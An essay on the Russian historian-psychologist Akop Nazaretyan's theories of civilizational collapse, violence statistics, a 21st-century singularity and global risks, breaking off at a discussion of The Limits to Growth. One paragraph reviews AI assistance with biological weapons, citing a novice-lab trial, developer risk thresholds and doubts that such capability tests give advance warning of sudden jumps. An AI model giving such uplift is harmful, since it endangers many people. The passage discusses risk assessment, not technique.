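# Akop Nazaretyan on Existential Risk, Technological Optimism and Ecological Pessimism

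## What did Nazaretyan think makes societies destroy themselves?

Akop Pogosovich Nazaretyan (5 May 1948 – 15 February 2019) thought that a society destroys itself when the power of its tools outgrows the habits and values that restrain their use. He was a Russian psychologist and theorist of history who studied how civilizations collapse. He was a senior researcher at the Institute of Oriental Studies of the Russian Academy of Sciences and a full professor at Moscow State University. He also edited the journal *Historical Psychology & Sociology* and directed a centre for long-range history and forecasting, according to the Sociostudies profile *Nazaretyan, Akop P*. His books in Russian include *Intelligence in the Universe* (1991), *Aggression, Morals and the Crises in World Cultural Development* (1995), *Civilization Crises within the Context of Big History* (2001) and *Anthropology of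 Violence and Culture of Self-Organization* (2007). *Evolution of Non-violence* (2010) presented his argument in English.

Nazaretyan studied megahistory, which English-speaking scholars usually call Big History. It treats cosmic, biological and human history as one process that starts with the Big Bang. In *Western and Russian Traditions of Big History* (2005), he complained that most Western authors explained the growth of complexity through matter and energy alone and left out the mind. According to the physicist Alexander Panov in *Akop Nazaretyan's contributions to the big history research* (2023), Nazaretyan started by asking how anything complex can arise when the second law of thermodynamics has everything drifting towards disorder. He answered that an organism or a society keeps its order by drawing energy from its surroundings, which damages them, and that this damage eventually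 harms the organism or society too. He believed that most extinct civilizations had died this way, and that invaders and epidemics usually finished off societies that had already undermined themselves.

### From instinct to culture

Nazaretyan's theory starts from a claim by Konrad Lorenz, the Austrian zoologist who wrote *On Aggression*, that species with dangerous natural weapons also have strong inhibitions against using them on their own kind. Lions would soon wipe themselves out without these inhibitions, while doves hardly need them because a dove cannot easily kill another dove. On this view, our ancestor *Australopithecus* was like the dove. It had no fangs or claws to speak of, so it had little instinct against killing its own kind.

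Stone tools upset this arrangement. Nazaretyan, in *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes* (2009), argued that the first toolmakers, more than two million years ago, acquired a killing power that no instinct held in check, and that most toolmaking groups died out as a result. Korotayev, in *Book review* (2008), repeats Nazaretyan's description of these creatures as "doves with hawk's beaks".

Nazaretyan thought that something close to mental illness saved the survivors. Animals with normal drives would have gone on killing one another. The groups that lived had anxious, suggestible members who feared that the dead would return for revenge, which made them afraid to kill companions and gave them a reason to look after sick ones. He took archaeological signs of care for the disabled as evidence. In his account, this fear was the first cultural regulation, his term for the values, norms and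 habits of thought by which a society restrains aggression and short-sighted use of its tools. It worked partly by redirecting aggression. In *The Educational Potential of Synergetics* (2014), Nazaretyan wrote that early groups limited violence among their own members by turning it on strangers.

Korotayev, a friendly reviewer, called this story "rather hypothetical", and it seems weaker than that. Fossils can't show fear, and affection would explain care for the disabled just as well as terror does. Nazaretyan also reports a calculation by the biologist E. O. Wilson that lions kill each other more often, relative to their numbers, than humans do. He took this as a sign that culture has been effective at limiting human violence. But it also suggests that lions' instinctive restraint is weaker than Lorenz believed, and the idea of a lost balance depends on that restraint.

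The later theory does not depend on the origin story. Its central idea is the law of techno-humanitarian balance: the more powerful a society's technologies of production and war are, the better its restraints on behaviour must be if it is to survive. In the 1991 book he had called it the "law of evolutionary correlations", as Panov notes in his obituary of Nazaretyan, *А. П. Назаретян и универсальная эволюция* (2019). The law operates by selection, because societies whose restraints lag behind their technologies ruin their land or exhaust themselves through violence, while those whose restraints catch up survive.

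Nazaretyan listed seven turning points at which some part of humanity did catch up. Panov combined that list with the geological record of life and found that the intervals between transitions kept shrinking, and Nazaretyan later based much of his forecasting on this result. The clearest of the seven cases is iron. Bronze weapons were heavy and expensive, so wars were fought by small professional armies. Iron, which spread from the 12th and 11th centuries BC, made it possible to arm the whole male population at a time when kings still carved boasts about how many people they had slaughtered. War became so bloody, he argued, that the most advanced states were in danger of running out of men. The cultural response was what historians call the Axial Age, around the middle of the first millennium BC, when the Buddha, Confucius, Socrates and the Hebrew prophets taught universal ideas of good and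 evil. Rulers changed too. When Cyrus of Persia took Babylon in 539 BC, he announced that he had come to protect its people and gods from their own bad king.

But the new morality came some five centuries after the new weapons, so it could have had many other causes. Nazaretyan also thought such recoveries were rare, and that they happened in large regions with many cultures, where some marginal and formerly despised group already had the habits needed in the new conditions.

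### Two kinds of sustainability

Nazaretyan put the law into two short equations. The first concerns internal sustainability, a society's capacity to avoid catastrophes of its own making:

Si = f1(R) / f2(T)

Si is the society's internal sustainability, R is the quality of its cultural regulation, and T is its technological potential. T is always above zero, because a group without any tools is a herd governed by biology. The functions f1 and f2 convert regulation and technology into quantities so that one can be divided by the other. Nazaretyan did not specify their form. R has at least three components: the complexity of the social organization, the amount of information the culture carries, and the "cognitive complexity" of the average member, which is roughly the number of independent considerations a person brings to a judgement.

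The second equation concerns external sustainability, the capacity to withstand shocks from outside, such as a drought or an invasion:

Se = g(T...)

Here g is a function that rises with technology, and the dots stand for other influences that he did not specify.

Technology therefore raises Se, but it lowers Si if regulation doesn't keep up. A people that learns to dam rivers and store grain can survive a dry year that would have starved their grandparents, so Se has gone up. But they can also exhaust an entire valley, and a foolish order from the capital can now ruin a province where it once would have ruined a village. If f2(T) doubles and regulation stays the same, Si falls by half. Nazaretyan called such a society less "fool-proof". As evidence that technology raises Se, he pointed to disaster statistics, in which natural hazards do more financial damage but kill fewer people in technologically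 advanced countries. Confucian China was his example of the opposite imbalance, with regulation far ahead of technology. It was stable to the point of stagnation, and Nazaretyan remarks that its inventions went into toys and household comforts instead of tools and weapons.

He illustrated a sudden imbalance with a story from the Vietnam War. A tribe of Mountain Khmer, hunters with a Stone Age way of life, got hold of American carbines. In his 2009 version, they learned to use the guns, exterminated the game and shot each other, after which the survivors left the mountains and disappeared. T had skipped several historical stages while R had not changed, and Si collapsed.

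Nazaretyan took the story from a 1994 article by S. A. Pegov and Yu. G. Puzachenko, and he gives no place, date or number of dead. When he told it again in 2014, the hunters still destroyed the game, abandoned their home and fell into decline, but he left out the mutual killing, which was the part about failed restraint on violence. People living beside a war also have other reasons to leave their hills. Nazaretyan granted that such cases are artificial, because the weapons came from outside. He valued them because the ruin comes quickly, whereas in ordinary history, he thought, it may come centuries after the new tool that causes it.

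### The mood before a crisis

In those slower cases regulation does more than lag. It gets worse, and Nazaretyan the psychologist was most interested in why.

Nazaretyan thought that the easy successes new tools bring make people feel they can do anything with impunity. The world's resources seem inexhaustible, and people's needs grow as fast as they satisfy them. Politicians and the public start to want "small victorious wars" against opponents who will resist, but not too much. Nazaretyan called this condition "catastrophophilia", a word he borrowed from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. As an example, he pointed to photographs from August 1914 of happy crowds in Petrograd, Berlin, Vienna and Paris after the declarations of war.

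He used laboratory psychology to connect this euphoria to his equation. According to the Yerkes–Dodson law, strong motivation improves performance on simple tasks and worsens it on complicated ones. Experiments by the Russian psychologist V. F. Petrenko found that emotional tension reduces cognitive complexity, so that people judge a situation along fewer dimensions. Cognitive complexity is part of R, so euphoria lowers the numerator of the fraction while technology raises the denominator. Leaders start to see their problems as simple at a time when those problems have become harder.

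The last stage comes from the American sociologist James Davies, who found that revolutions tend to follow a period of improvement. Expectations rise along with living standards and keep rising after the improvement stops, perhaps because the small war grew larger than expected and wasn't won. People then look for someone to blame, and they direct their aggression at their own society because they can no longer direct it at outsiders.

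Nazaretyan concluded that an observer could diagnose a coming crisis from the public mood while the economy was still booming. If true, this is the most useful claim in the theory, but he reached it by looking back from crises that had happened. To test whether the symptoms predict a crisis, one would also have to count the confident, greedy, warlike periods that did not end in one, and he offers no such count. The judgement of a tense person in a laboratory is also weak evidence about the judgement of a state, which has ministries, rival factions and sometimes a free press.

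### Can anyone measure it?

The equations are less exact than they look. In 2009 Nazaretyan wrote that the definitions of f1 and f2, and the methods for estimating the variables, were "under consideration". Five years later a group of historians, anthropologists, psychologists, biophysicists and mathematicians was still working on them for him. *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (2017) repeats the fraction as an "initial and rough guide". The one measure he proposed for internal sustainability, the number of catastrophes relative to population, is backwards because a society with more catastrophes would score higher.

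Without a measure of R, the theory risks being circular. One could attribute any collapse to regulation that was too weak for the society's technology, and any survival to regulation that was strong enough, so no possible history could contradict the theory. Testing it would require scoring regulation in advance, for example from law codes or the complexity of political speech, and then checking whether low scores predict collapse better than drought or bad harvests do.

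The selection mechanism is also unclear. An unbalanced society might understandably perish, but it is harder to explain how restraint builds up in the survivors or how they pass it on. In a tribute included in Sociostudies' *Akop Nazaretyan passed away* (2019), David Christian recalled that he always pressed Nazaretyan "on the evolutionary mechanisms involved".

Nazaretyan called the pattern a law, but in 2009 he wrote that although a great deal of evidence supported it, "its universal character remains hypothetical". He looked for testable consequences, and the main one was about killing.

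### Counting the dead

If culture has kept up with weapons, people should not be killing each other at a higher rate than before, even though they live closer together and can kill far more easily. Nazaretyan measured this with the Bloodshed Ratio, which divides the number of killings in a period, counting deaths from war, political repression and everyday violence, by the population of that period. For a century, he used the sum of the world's population at the start, middle and end, as a stand-in for three generations. The first three rows below come from the 2009 article, and the last comes from the 2017 article.

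| Killing counted | Deaths | Population | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wars, 19th century | 35 million | 3 billion | 1.2% |
| Wars, 20th century | 100–120 million | 10.1 billion | 1.0–1.2% |
| All violence, 20th century | no total given | 10.1 billion | up to 4–5% |
| All violence, 2000–2010 | about 500,000 a year | nearly 7 billion | 7 per 100,000 a year |

The two war ratios are practically the same, so on these numbers war did not become less deadly relative to population between the age of the musket and the age of the hydrogen bomb. A level ratio is still remarkable given how much more powerful weapons became. It may also be all that the law requires, since the ratio should stay level if restraint merely keeps pace with weapons. Nazaretyan made the stronger claim that killing fell relative to population, though irregularly, over millennia. To support it he needed evidence from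 older societies and about killing outside war.

For older societies, Nazaretyan relied on Jared Diamond, who wrote that murder is a leading cause of death in bands and tribes. He also drew on the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who compared Aboriginal warfare with the Second World War and found that only the Soviet Union lost a larger share of its people than tribes usually did. Nazaretyan took Diamond's murders to include infanticide, the killing of the old and headhunting, so part of the contrast with modern societies depends on which deaths are counted. Anthropologists also disagree about how violent early hunters were. Some think the archaeological record shows violence rising with the first states and falling only later, which would make those hunters much less murderous than he supposed.

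Some of the figures also vary. The usual estimates of world population for 1800, 1850 and 1900 add up to nearly 4 billion, and dividing deaths by that total makes the 19th century slightly more peaceful than the 20th. But in 2017 Nazaretyan cited Chinese historians for 60 to 100 million deaths in the Opium Wars and the Taiping rebellion alone, two or three times his earlier figure for the whole world in that century. Including those deaths makes the 19th century far bloodier than the 20th and the decline reappears, but the trend is weak because it depends on the death toll of one country.

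Nazaretyan also says, without giving a source, that the Thirty Years' War killed 80 to 90 percent of the adult men of Central Europe. Historians more often estimate that the Holy Roman Empire lost roughly 15 to 35 percent of its population, mostly to disease and hunger. The figure matters because he uses the war as the bloody end of one era, which makes the next era look restrained by comparison.

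The recent decline looks the steepest, but his figures probably overstate it. At the rate he gives for the 2000s, a century with 7 billion people would see 50 million killings, or about 0.24 percent on his three-generation scale. That is about a twentieth of his upper estimate for the 20th century. But his estimate of 4 to 5 percent of 10.1 billion people comes to 400 to 500 million deaths, while he also says that war, repression and everyday violence killed roughly equal numbers, which would make the total at most 360 million. Even that lower total implies more than a million ordinary murders a year in a world with half today's population, so I would not put much weight on it. His figure for the 2000s, meanwhile, may be too low. The World Health Organization's 2002 report on violence, which he cites, estimated about 520,000 homicides and 310,000 war deaths for the year 2000.

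Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb object more generally to claims that war has declined. A handful of enormous wars account for most war deaths, and wars of that size come at long and irregular intervals. An average over a period that misses one will understate the danger, and a few quiet decades cannot show that the risk has fallen. This objection weakens Nazaretyan's claim about the record-breaking 2000s more than his comparison with the Stone Age, which also rests on everyday killing. Nazaretyan cites Taleb's paper on the subject in *The Polyfurcation Century* (2018), but only as part of a 2016 discussion about war and peace. He then repeats that the ratio has fallen, without addressing the objection.

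He did not expect the low numbers to last. By 2017 he was writing that things had worsened since 2011, and later data on war support this. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded about 160,000 deaths from organized violence in 2024, several times the level of the mid-2000s, and more conflicts involving states than in any other year since 1946. Homicide has not risen in the same way. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime counted some 458,000 victims in 2021, slightly fewer than its earlier count for 2010. Adding the 2021 homicides to the 2024 deaths from organized violence gives between 7 and 8 killings per 100,000 people, close to the rate that Nazaretyan had called a historical record of nonviolence.

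## Why did he think civilization might not survive the 21st century?

Nazaretyan believed that a curve of evolutionary change indicated a decisive turning point around 2050. He also saw three dangers that could make civilization fail at that point: cheap and widely available means of destruction, a build-up of harmful mutations, and ideologies that depend on having an enemy.

### The curve

Writers on Big History list the turning points of the past, such as the first animals, stone tools, farming and the steam engine, and the gaps between them get shorter towards the present. In 1996 the Australian economist Graeme Snooks proposed that change had speeded up about threefold from one great transformation to the next. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted several such lists in 2005 and found the same acceleration. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, gave it a formula.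 He listed 19 transitions, from the origin of life about 4 billion years ago to the information revolution of 1950, and fitted them to this equation:

t_n = t* − T/α^n

Here t_n is the date of the nth transition, T is the length of the whole process, and α is the factor by which each interval is shorter than the one before. The dates approach t*, the singularity, but never pass it.

Panov found that α was about 2.67. The first interval on his list, between the origin of life and the time when oxygen began to poison early microbes, lasted 2.5 billion years. Dividing repeatedly by 2.67 gives intervals of roughly 940 million years, 350 million, 130 million, 49 million and so on. There is no last interval, but they shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total of 2.5 billion ÷ (1 − 1/2.67), or about 4 billion years. If a process began 4 billion years ago and follows this rule, its intervals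 therefore shrink to zero about now. Since nothing real can go through infinitely many revolutions in a few years, the rule has to break down.

Intervals of millions of years cannot fix a date to within a decade, so the result depends on the last few transitions and the fitting method. Panov got 2004, give or take 15 years. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, used a different method on nearly the same list and got 2027. He got 2029 from a list by Theodore Modis that Kurzweil had used. But Nazaretyan wrote that Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil had almost unanimously arrived at the middle of the century. Korotayev objected that Snooks had calculated no date at all and that Kurzweil had never formally extrapolated the curve. Kurzweil's well-known date of 2045 comes from the growth of computing power and refers to an explosion of machine intelligence,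 which is not what Nazaretyan meant.

Panov was more cautious than Nazaretyan. He warned in 2005 that his formula "can not be used for any serious prediction" of the far future. In *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations* (2015), he called the singularity "only a mathematical artifact" that marks a period of crises, roughly the first half of the 21st century. Nazaretyan's date falls just within that period, but a fifty-year range is a much less striking result than a single date.

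Korotayev had serious doubts that the acceleration was real until he compared Modis's list with Panov's. The two men had worked without knowing of each other and had used no source in common, and their lists differ in most details, yet almost the same equation fits both. This is the best evidence for the curve, but it is weaker than it looks. Panov wrote that one could safely move each of his dates by up to 30 percent, so a good fit is not hard to get. He also chose his transitions partly by criteria that Nazaretyan had proposed, so Nazaretyan could not count the curve as independent support. And because people know recent history in more detail than ancient history, the turning points on any list will tend to cluster near the compiler's own time. Korotayev mentions that the American historian Henry Adams made a similar calculation in 1909 and got 1921, or 2025 in a second version.

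Dobrolyubov, in *Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition to the New Phase*, objected that the list mixes unlike events. An extrapolation has to track one quantity throughout, such as the number of people or the number of transistors on a chip, and the Cambrian explosion and the arrival of electricity have no common unit. His own model covers only changes in the structure of society since the Neolithic. These come every 1,893 years, without accelerating, and lead to a single global society in AD 3930. That date is no more reliable than the others, but it shows how much the answer depends on which events one counts.

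Korotayev accepted the acceleration but did not expect a crisis. He compared the curve with world population, which Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had extrapolated in 1960 until it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to fall behind their curve in the early 1970s, and on the predicted date the world had a little over 8 billion people. Korotayev thinks evolution as a whole will behave the same way. He sees the singularity as an inflection point after which change continues at an ever slower pace, and he thinks the slowdown has already begun. He is clearly right about population, but his case is weaker for technology because AI has advanced so quickly since he wrote. Korotayev and LePoire, in *The Singularity in Big History*, report that specialists still disagree about whether to expect more acceleration, a slowdown, a levelling off or a collapse, and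 that some see no pattern at all.

### Three possible outcomes

Nazaretyan concluded from the curve that evolution on Earth could not go on as it had for 4 billion years. He described what might follow in terms of attractors, which are states that an unstable system may settle into.

The "simple" attractor is collapse, in which society breaks down, then the living world does too, leaving Earth as bare as the Moon or Mars. Nazaretyan's *Середина XXI века* ("The Middle of the 21st Century", 2013) lists wars with new and cheap weapons, a global ecological catastrophe and the biological degeneration of humanity as possible causes. The collapse might take a few days or several thousand years. In 2018 he borrowed T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper instead of a bang, and suggested that most people would hardly notice the start of a slide back to medieval conditions and then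 further.

In the "horizontal" attractor, civilization stops becoming more complex, perhaps because people move most of their activities into virtual reality. Nazaretyan compared this state to the bright communist tomorrow that Soviet citizens had once expected. He thought it could last a long time but would still end in decay.

The "vertical" attractor is a move to a cosmic stage, in which intelligence, probably no longer purely human, begins to shape the universe beyond Earth. Nazaretyan did not think this would be idyllic. He believed progress had only ever been an alternative to destruction, and this move would require radical changes to the mind and the body that supports it.

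Life on Earth had taken the vertical path at every earlier turning point, but this did not reassure him, because humans would not exist if it had failed at any of them. He assumed that life on most other planets had failed.

The scheme gives no probabilities. It also leaves out the future that Korotayev expects, in which complexity keeps increasing for a long time at a falling rate. And if the curve is unreliable, the scheme gives no reason to think the choice must come by 2050, so the case for urgency depends on the dangers themselves.

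### Knowledge-enabled destruction

Nazaretyan distinguished a menace, which is anything that could do harm, from a danger, which also depends on how ready people are for it. He noted that people have more accidents at home than outside because they relax there. By the same reasoning, he thought nuclear war had become much less likely since the 1950s and 1960s because humanity had adjusted to the threat. He worried more about technologies that were too new for people to have adjusted to.

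In 2000, the computer engineer Bill Joy wrote that the age of weapons of mass destruction was giving way to an age of knowledge-enabled mass destruction, which requires knowledge and cheap tools instead of a state's arsenal. Only a government can build a fleet of ballistic missiles, but Nazaretyan argued that as education spreads and equipment gets cheaper, the new weapons will pass to "irresponsible fanatics" or to people who are merely careless.

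He also thought the line between war and peace was fading. By his count, up to 25 million people died in the Cold War, although states had officially declared no more than four wars since 1945. After the Nuremberg trials condemned war as a crime, governments looked for other names for it, as with the "humanitarian" bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. He thought the line between weapons and ordinary tools was fading too, and compared this to the Old Stone Age, when people made no such distinction.

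The war in Ukraine supports his point about tools, since both armies have turned cheap civilian drones into major weapons. The evidence that small groups can kill on a huge scale is more mixed. Making chemical and biological weapons takes practical skill as well as knowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed little more than a dozen people, and its biological weapons failed.

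AI might supply some of that skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. But those models date from mid-2025, and AI developers have since become more worried. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has one risk threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for new types. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden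 jump in ability. The danger Joy warned of is probably closer than it was when Nazaretyan wrote, though nobody has yet shown that an untrained person with an AI model could produce a weapon that kills thousands.

### Harmful mutations

Nazaretyan thought the success of medicine had created a danger. He wrote that only a third of English children lived past the age of five in the early 19th century, whereas in rich countries today fewer than one in a hundred die in childhood. Many people whom disease would once have killed now grow up and pass on their genes, so harmful mutations accumulate, a burden geneticists call the genetic load. Nazaretyan extrapolated the trend and concluded that it could irreversibly affect human brains around the middle of the 21st century, unless genetic engineering or some other technology prevented it.

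Some geneticists share this worry but expect a slower decline. Michael Lynch, in *Rate, molecular spectrum, and consequences of human mutation* (2010), estimated that without natural selection human fitness would fall by at least 1 percent per generation, and perhaps several percent. He expected a substantial decline in industrialized societies over the next few centuries. In *Mutation and Human Exceptionalism* (2016), he added that the brain is especially vulnerable because mutations in so many genes can affect it. Nazaretyan's 2017 article appeared little more than one generation before 2050, so at Lynch's rates the further loss by then would be a few percent at most. Peter Keightley, in *Rates and Fitness Consequences of New Mutations in Humans* (2012), doubted that anyone would be able to detect a decline in the foreseeable future.

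Nazaretyan gave no rate of his own, and his starting figure seems to be reversed. Historians usually estimate that about a third of English children at that time died before the age of five and about two thirds survived. Natural selection has therefore weakened much less than he supposed, and this is the least convincing of his three dangers.

### The need for an enemy

Nazaretyan thought the central danger was ideology, meaning any religious or political creed that divides people into "us" and "them". He explained the danger by what he called the law of delayed dysfunction, under which a mechanism that keeps a system stable at one stage becomes destructive at a later one.

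He argued that having an enemy was useful for most of history. Tribes, states, churches and classes, like the earliest groups, kept peace among their members at the expense of outsiders. When one creed spread across a large region, its followers split into sects or nations and again had outsiders to fight. Humanity could survive this as long as its weapons were weak. With modern weapons, a group that attacks its enemies may destroy itself along with them.

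The enemy also gave people something to live for, which is why Nazaretyan put the meaning of life at the centre of the century's global problems. He thought the ideologies of the 20th century, including liberal democracy, no longer inspired people. Many felt lost without an "us" and a "them" and were turning back to religious or national fundamentalism. He believed long periods of peace made this worse. In his 2013 article, he wrote that some groups of neurons produce fear and anger, and that they become easier to trigger when nothing has triggered them for a long time. People then look for a conflict and an ideology that justifies it. He had hoped films and computer games would satisfy this need, but by 2017 he thought he might have underestimated how quickly the public mood could change.

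He offered little evidence for this. He reported that leading politicians habitually linked words like "union" with the word "against", but did not say how many speeches he had analysed. The claim about neurons has an obvious counterexample in Sweden, which has not been at war since 1814 and whose people have shown no sign of longing for one. He was more convincing in saying that leaders use enemies to unite their followers. But states also fight over land, security and their rulers' ambitions, and those causes would remain even if everyone gave up ideology.

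### From even odds to worse

In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization a 50:50 chance of surviving the 21st century. Nazaretyan wrote in 2017 that he had made the same estimate at the time but now found it "too optimistic". Neither man calculated the figure, and Nazaretyan did not offer a new one.

He dated the change from 2011, the end of the decade in which he had found record low violence. He did not name an event, but 2011 was the year NATO bombed Libya and the Syrian civil war began. In his view the trouble had started in the late 1990s, when victory in the Cold War made Americans overconfident and a similar mood appeared in parts of the Muslim world. The fall of the Soviet Union had also left an opening for terrorist groups that the two blocs had sponsored and then abandoned. Nazaretyan compared these groups to the feral dogs that move in after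 hunters have shot the wolves. Since 2011, he thought, the taste for "small victorious wars" had spread to other regions, governments had been abandoning international law, and political leaders had become worse at thinking ahead than those of the 1950s to 1980s.

The later rise in war deaths suggests that he noticed a real change early. But his account was one-sided, because he criticized Western elites and did not mention Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which its leaders apparently expected to win within days, fits his description of a small victorious war better than any example he gave. The older leaders he admired had also brought the world close to nuclear war over Cuba, and most of the 25 million deaths he attributed to the Cold War occurred while they were in power.

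### A common cause

Nazaretyan's remedy was to unite people around a common cause instead of a common enemy. He pointed to social psychology experiments showing this was possible. In the classic one, at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma in 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif divided 22 boys at a summer camp into two groups and had them compete for prizes. The groups were soon insulting each other and raiding each other's cabins. Shared meals and films did not help. Sherif's team then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a truck that would not start, and after several of these the hostility faded.

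This is weak evidence for a plan to save the world. The boys came from similar families and had been rivals for only a few days, and adults controlled what happened to them. The staff also blamed vandals for the trouble with the water, so the boys had a common enemy even when they were working on a shared problem.

Nazaretyan had a better example in Cold War agreements, such as the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. He saw them as a new kind of coalition, directed against a shared threat instead of an opponent. However, the governments that signed the test ban in 1963 kept their ideologies and remained enemies. Nazaretyan thought people had to give up "us" and "them" before they could cooperate to survive, but this example suggests they don't.

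He set out his own plan in a paper that the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm had invited him to write in December 2016. He wanted an international network of clubs and public universities, possibly supported by UNESCO, to teach a three-part course. Students would first learn how the cosmos, life and humanity developed as one process. They would then study how new technologies had brought disasters until values caught up. Finally, they would examine forecasts of the future and see why no nation or religion could have a future separate from everyone else's. Teachers would adapt the course to local traditions. Nazaretyan proposed appealing to politicians' ambition by arguing that those who first built their programmes on these ideas would gain an advantage over rivals and win international support. He estimated that organizing the work would take about half a year and that the full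 campaign could start a year after that.

Even on that schedule there was little time. A student who took the course at 20 in 2019 would be 51 in 2050, about the age at which people come to run governments, so the plan would have had to reach many millions almost at once. Nazaretyan wrote that most people had never been very ready to accept such ideals, and in his account of the Iron Age the new morality came about five centuries after the new weapons. His own country, Russia, has since moved in the opposite direction, introducing weekly patriotic lessons in its schools in September 2022. Treaties can work much faster. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the test ban within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis.

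## Why did he reject both technological optimism and ecological pessimism?

Nazaretyan thought that optimists and pessimists made the same mistake of extending a recent trend in a single field, such as farming, energy or space travel, as if people would not change their behaviour in response. In 2018 he called this kind of straight-line forecast the main cause of error in predictions about society. Forecasters look back over too short a period, so a passing trend seems permanent. Because they study the economy or the environment alone, they also leave out psychology, which he thought had a growing influence on events.

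Nazaretyan had examples on both sides. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that an unchecked population keeps doubling while the food supply grows only by equal amounts, so hunger must limit the population. The world's population has since grown from about 1 billion to more than 8 billion, and people eat better on average because farmers raised their yields and parents later chose to have fewer children. Nazaretyan also used the story that Londoners once expected horse traffic to bury their streets in manure.

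Nazaretyan's examples of optimism included Soviet hopes of sanatoria on the Moon. These hopes were not absurd, since the first Moon landing came only twelve years after the first satellite, but nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. He also counted the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama as an optimist for suggesting in 1989 that history might have ended with liberal democracy as the final form of government.

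Some of these examples are weak. The manure story is probably a legend, since nobody has found the 1894 newspaper article it supposedly came from. Fukuyama did consider psychology, and he ended his essay by wondering whether boredom would restart history. That is close to Nazaretyan's fear that long periods of peace make people miss having enemies. A list of famous failures is also weak evidence of how often simple forecasts fail. In 1958 the United Nations projected a world population of about 6.3 billion for 2000, and the real figure was about 6.1 billion.

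### Menace, danger and risk

Bad forecasts mattered to Nazaretyan because they affect how people prepare. He added a third term, risk, to his distinction between menace and danger. Risk is the probability that danger will grow because of something people do or fail to do. For example, a river that may flood is a menace to a town, but the danger also depends on the state of the flood banks and the evacuation plan. If the council lets the banks crumble, it risks increasing the danger even though the river has not changed.

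On these definitions, danger can grow while the menace shrinks. Nazaretyan's example of accidents at home does not show this well, because people spend most of their time at home and would have many accidents there even if they stayed alert. Floods are better evidence. The geographer Gilbert White observed in the mid-20th century that American flood losses kept rising while the government built more levees and dams, partly because people felt safe enough to build on the land they protected.

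Nazaretyan thought a feeling of doom was dangerous too. He called it "the rabbit's attitude" and believed that people who feel helpless do not prepare. Research on health campaigns gives him some support. In a 2000 review, Kim Witte and Mike Allen found that frightening messages work best when they also offer people something effective to do, and that people tend to dismiss them otherwise. But most of these studies looked at individuals deciding about their own health, and a government may react differently.

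### Forecasts that change the outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton called a prophecy self-fulfilling when belief in it makes it come true. If enough depositors think a sound bank is about to fail and withdraw their money, it fails. Nazaretyan suspected that expecting war was helping to bring it about in a similar way. Most participants in a 2016 discussion at the Nobel Peace Institute concluded that a new world war was inevitable this century, and in 2017 Sweden brought back the conscription it had dropped seven years before.

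He did not show that the discussion had influenced Sweden, whose government said it introduced conscription because security was worsening and there were too few volunteers. By his own definitions, conscription might even have reduced the danger by making the country better prepared.

He also wrote of a "self-NON-fulfilling" prophecy, one that does not come true because people react to it. A timely warning can lead people to avoid a disaster, and confidence in success can make them careless enough to fail. Nazaretyan credited the Club of Rome, an international group of businessmen, statesmen and scientists, with useful warnings. He thought debates about global threats since the early 1970s had influenced politicians and helped humanity get through the century.

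But when a disaster does not happen, the warning may have worked or may have been wrong. One fear Nazaretyan listed from that period was that the atmosphere would run out of oxygen. The geochemist Wallace Broecker had calculated in 1970 that burning all known reserves of fossil fuel would use less than 3 percent of the oxygen, so no warning was needed.

The history of the ozone layer supports his argument much better. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed to restrict the gases in 1987, and the layer is now slowly recovering.

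### The price of progress

Nazaretyan did not think that progress led "from the worse to the better". In his view, societies had changed because their old way of life was destroying them, and each solution had drawbacks. He wrote that 7.5 million hunter-gatherers had been enough to ruin ecosystems and wipe out most of the world's large animals near the end of the Old Stone Age. Farming later fed many more people from the same land, but the skeletons of many early farmers show that they were shorter and had worse teeth than the hunters before them.

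Nazaretyan thought technology could overcome most of the threats people expected, including population growth, energy shortages and harmful mutations. But he also thought each new technology would bring new dangers, which people would be slow to understand.

The history of fertilizer illustrates his point. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat unless chemists learned to make fertilizer from the nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber found a way about ten years later, and fertilizer made by his process now helps feed roughly half of humanity. The same process supplied Germany with explosives in the First World War, and nitrogen washing off fertilized fields kills fish in rivers and coastal waters.

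An optimist can accept all this and still say that life gets better, as long as the gains exceed the harms. Child deaths used to be common and are now rare in rich countries, as Nazaretyan himself pointed out. Not every advance rescues a society from ruin, either. Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine saved a great many lives, but 18th-century England was not about to collapse without it. Nazaretyan's argument counts against the belief that progress is automatic or harmless, but it does not show that progress is only a way of avoiding disaster.

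### His case against *The Limits to Growth*

His main target among pessimistic works was the 2004 update of *The Limits to Growth*, a book commissioned by the Club of Rome and first published in 1972. The book uses a computer model called World3 to explore how population and industry might develop up to 2100. The model tracks quantities such as people, factories, farmland and pollution, and calculates how each affects the others.

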